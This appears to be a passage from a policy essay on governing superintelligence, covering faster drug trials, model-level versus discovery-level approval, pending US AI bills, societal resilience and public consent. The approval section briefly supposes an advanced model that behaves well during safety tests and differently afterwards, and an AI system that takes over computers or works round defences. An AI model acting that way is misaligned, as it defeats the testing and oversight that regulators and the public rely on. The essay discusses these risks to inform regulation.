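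Better medicine would also lower the risk of dying while waiting for superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, a breakthrough cuts age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. A 50-year wait would then carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does today. People who want a slower approach to superintelligence therefore have a good reason to support faster drug trials.

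### Approving the model or each discovery

Regulators could apply their strictest checks to the AI model, to each of its discoveries, or to both. According to Carpenter and Ezell, approval regulation is workable for drugs because the regulator can identify the company and the molecule, can see that the trials are taking place, and knows many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage.

AI models fit this system badly. After a review, users can change a model with further training or connect it to new tools. Testers may also fail to imagine the harm that eventually occurs. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests on mortgage companies, but they didn't consider a severe enough fall in house prices. An advanced model might even behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

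Even an honest test that can reject a terrible model may not be precise enough to tell a fairly dangerous model from one that is twice as dangerous. Bostrom considers safety tests that a model fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. If that risk stayed fixed, a model with a 10 per cent risk would pass ten tests in a row 35 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent risk would do so 11 per cent of the time.

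Checking discoveries one by one avoids many of these problems. A drug designed by AI is still a particular molecule, and doctors can test it as they would any other. But the regulator sees only the discoveries that somebody submits, so it won't see a weapon or an AI system that takes over computers without permission. A regulator that checks the model has a chance to prevent those harms, and it has far fewer things to review because only a handful of companies train the most capable systems. It would have to check the model before the company uses it internally, because thieves could copy it before its release.

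Approval would therefore help most at the model level for harms that could spread before anyone stopped them, and at the product level for ordinary side effects. Neither check can replace the other. Testing a model won't reveal whether a drug it discovered damages the liver, and mistakenly approving a model allows people to use all of its capabilities.

The three main bills before the US Congress in December 2026 focus on AI models. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

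| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before every release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. This would give developers a reason to keep looking for harms that no test predicts. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately, long before most of the bill took effect.

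None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Letting states pass stronger laws gives the country more chances to learn which rules work, but companies have to follow several sets of rules.

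Carpenter and Ezell don't think the obstacles to approving AI models are permanent. In 1906 the US government could only remove bad drugs from sale. It gained the power to review drugs before sale in the 1930s, and only since 1962 has the law required proof that they work. Regulators developed their methods along with the science of clinical trials. That history suggests regulators can learn, but they may not have 56 years to do so with AI. A serious catastrophe could also leave no opportunity to improve the rules afterwards.

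### Preparing for the harms that get through

Any approval system will miss something, so Kapoor and colleagues want to make resilience central to AI safety. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected defence. Because they expect very capable models to remain widely available, making one company's model safe won't protect people from the others. They think slowing change can provide valuable time, but that it obstructs progress when people treat the status quo as the goal.

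Resilience measures can protect people even when nobody knows which attack is coming. A hospital that can run on paper for a week can cope with many kinds of computer failure. Clean indoor air protects against both natural and designed flu, and spare vaccine factories would shorten the wait for doses. These measures also protect against attacks by people who ignore approval rules.

Resilience measures have limits. A society might recover from a pandemic that killed one person in a hundred, but not from one that killed everyone. Resilience also offers less protection against an AI system that could look for a way round each defence. And somebody has to change building codes, approve new factories and persuade hospitals to practise for emergencies. If social limits slow everything equally, they slow these preparations too.

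### What would count as agreement?

Consent matters even when it makes nobody safer. An adult may refuse an operation that would save their life, and a surgeon who operated anyway would wrong them even if the surgery went perfectly. Similarly, a government that forced a useful technology on a town could leave the residents healthier and still treat them badly.

A count of the years of life gained leaves out people's other preferences. One reader who commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that ordinary people also want, for example, to live in a world they understand. That preference doesn't automatically outweigh someone else's wish to survive cancer. But if most people held it strongly, rapid change would harm them in a way that economic output and death rates don't measure.

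Few people could understand the details of what a superintelligence discovered. Medicine already faces a similar problem. In 2015 Tam and colleagues combined studies of clinical trial volunteers and found that about three quarters knew they could leave at any time, but only about half understood that chance decided which treatment they received. Patients can consent without knowing how a molecule works, but they need to know what the treatment is for, what could go wrong, what the alternatives are and that they may refuse.

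Even that would be impossible for every discovery. If a superintelligence produced 1,000 a week, a citizen who spent ten minutes on each would need 167 of the week's 168 hours. People would have to agree to a procedure and to those who ran it, much as airline passengers trust the people who certify aircraft. Denmark tried one such procedure beginning in 1987, when its Board of Technology gathered small panels of ordinary citizens who could spend days on a question that most voters never have time to study. The panels questioned experts on subjects such as gene technology and then published their own conclusions.

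Agreement to such a procedure would mean little unless people could change their minds. Voters would need a real chance to replace the officials or suspend the procedure, and independent experts would have to be able to challenge what the AI and its owner told the public. People would also have to be able to refuse a technology without losing their jobs or access to a doctor, because otherwise they wouldn't have freely accepted it.

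Polling can't settle the question either. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll in which American voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. That is a good reason for politicians to take the idea seriously, but respondents may want AI companies to slow down and still want a new cancer drug quickly.

Consent also protects people who want to say yes. A majority that stops willing people from taking a treatment is deciding what happens to their bodies, and should need evidence that the treatment would harm others. Collective refusal is much easier to justify when a change affects everyone and nobody can undo it. A gene drive should therefore need broader agreement than a pill, and launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone should need broader agreement than either.
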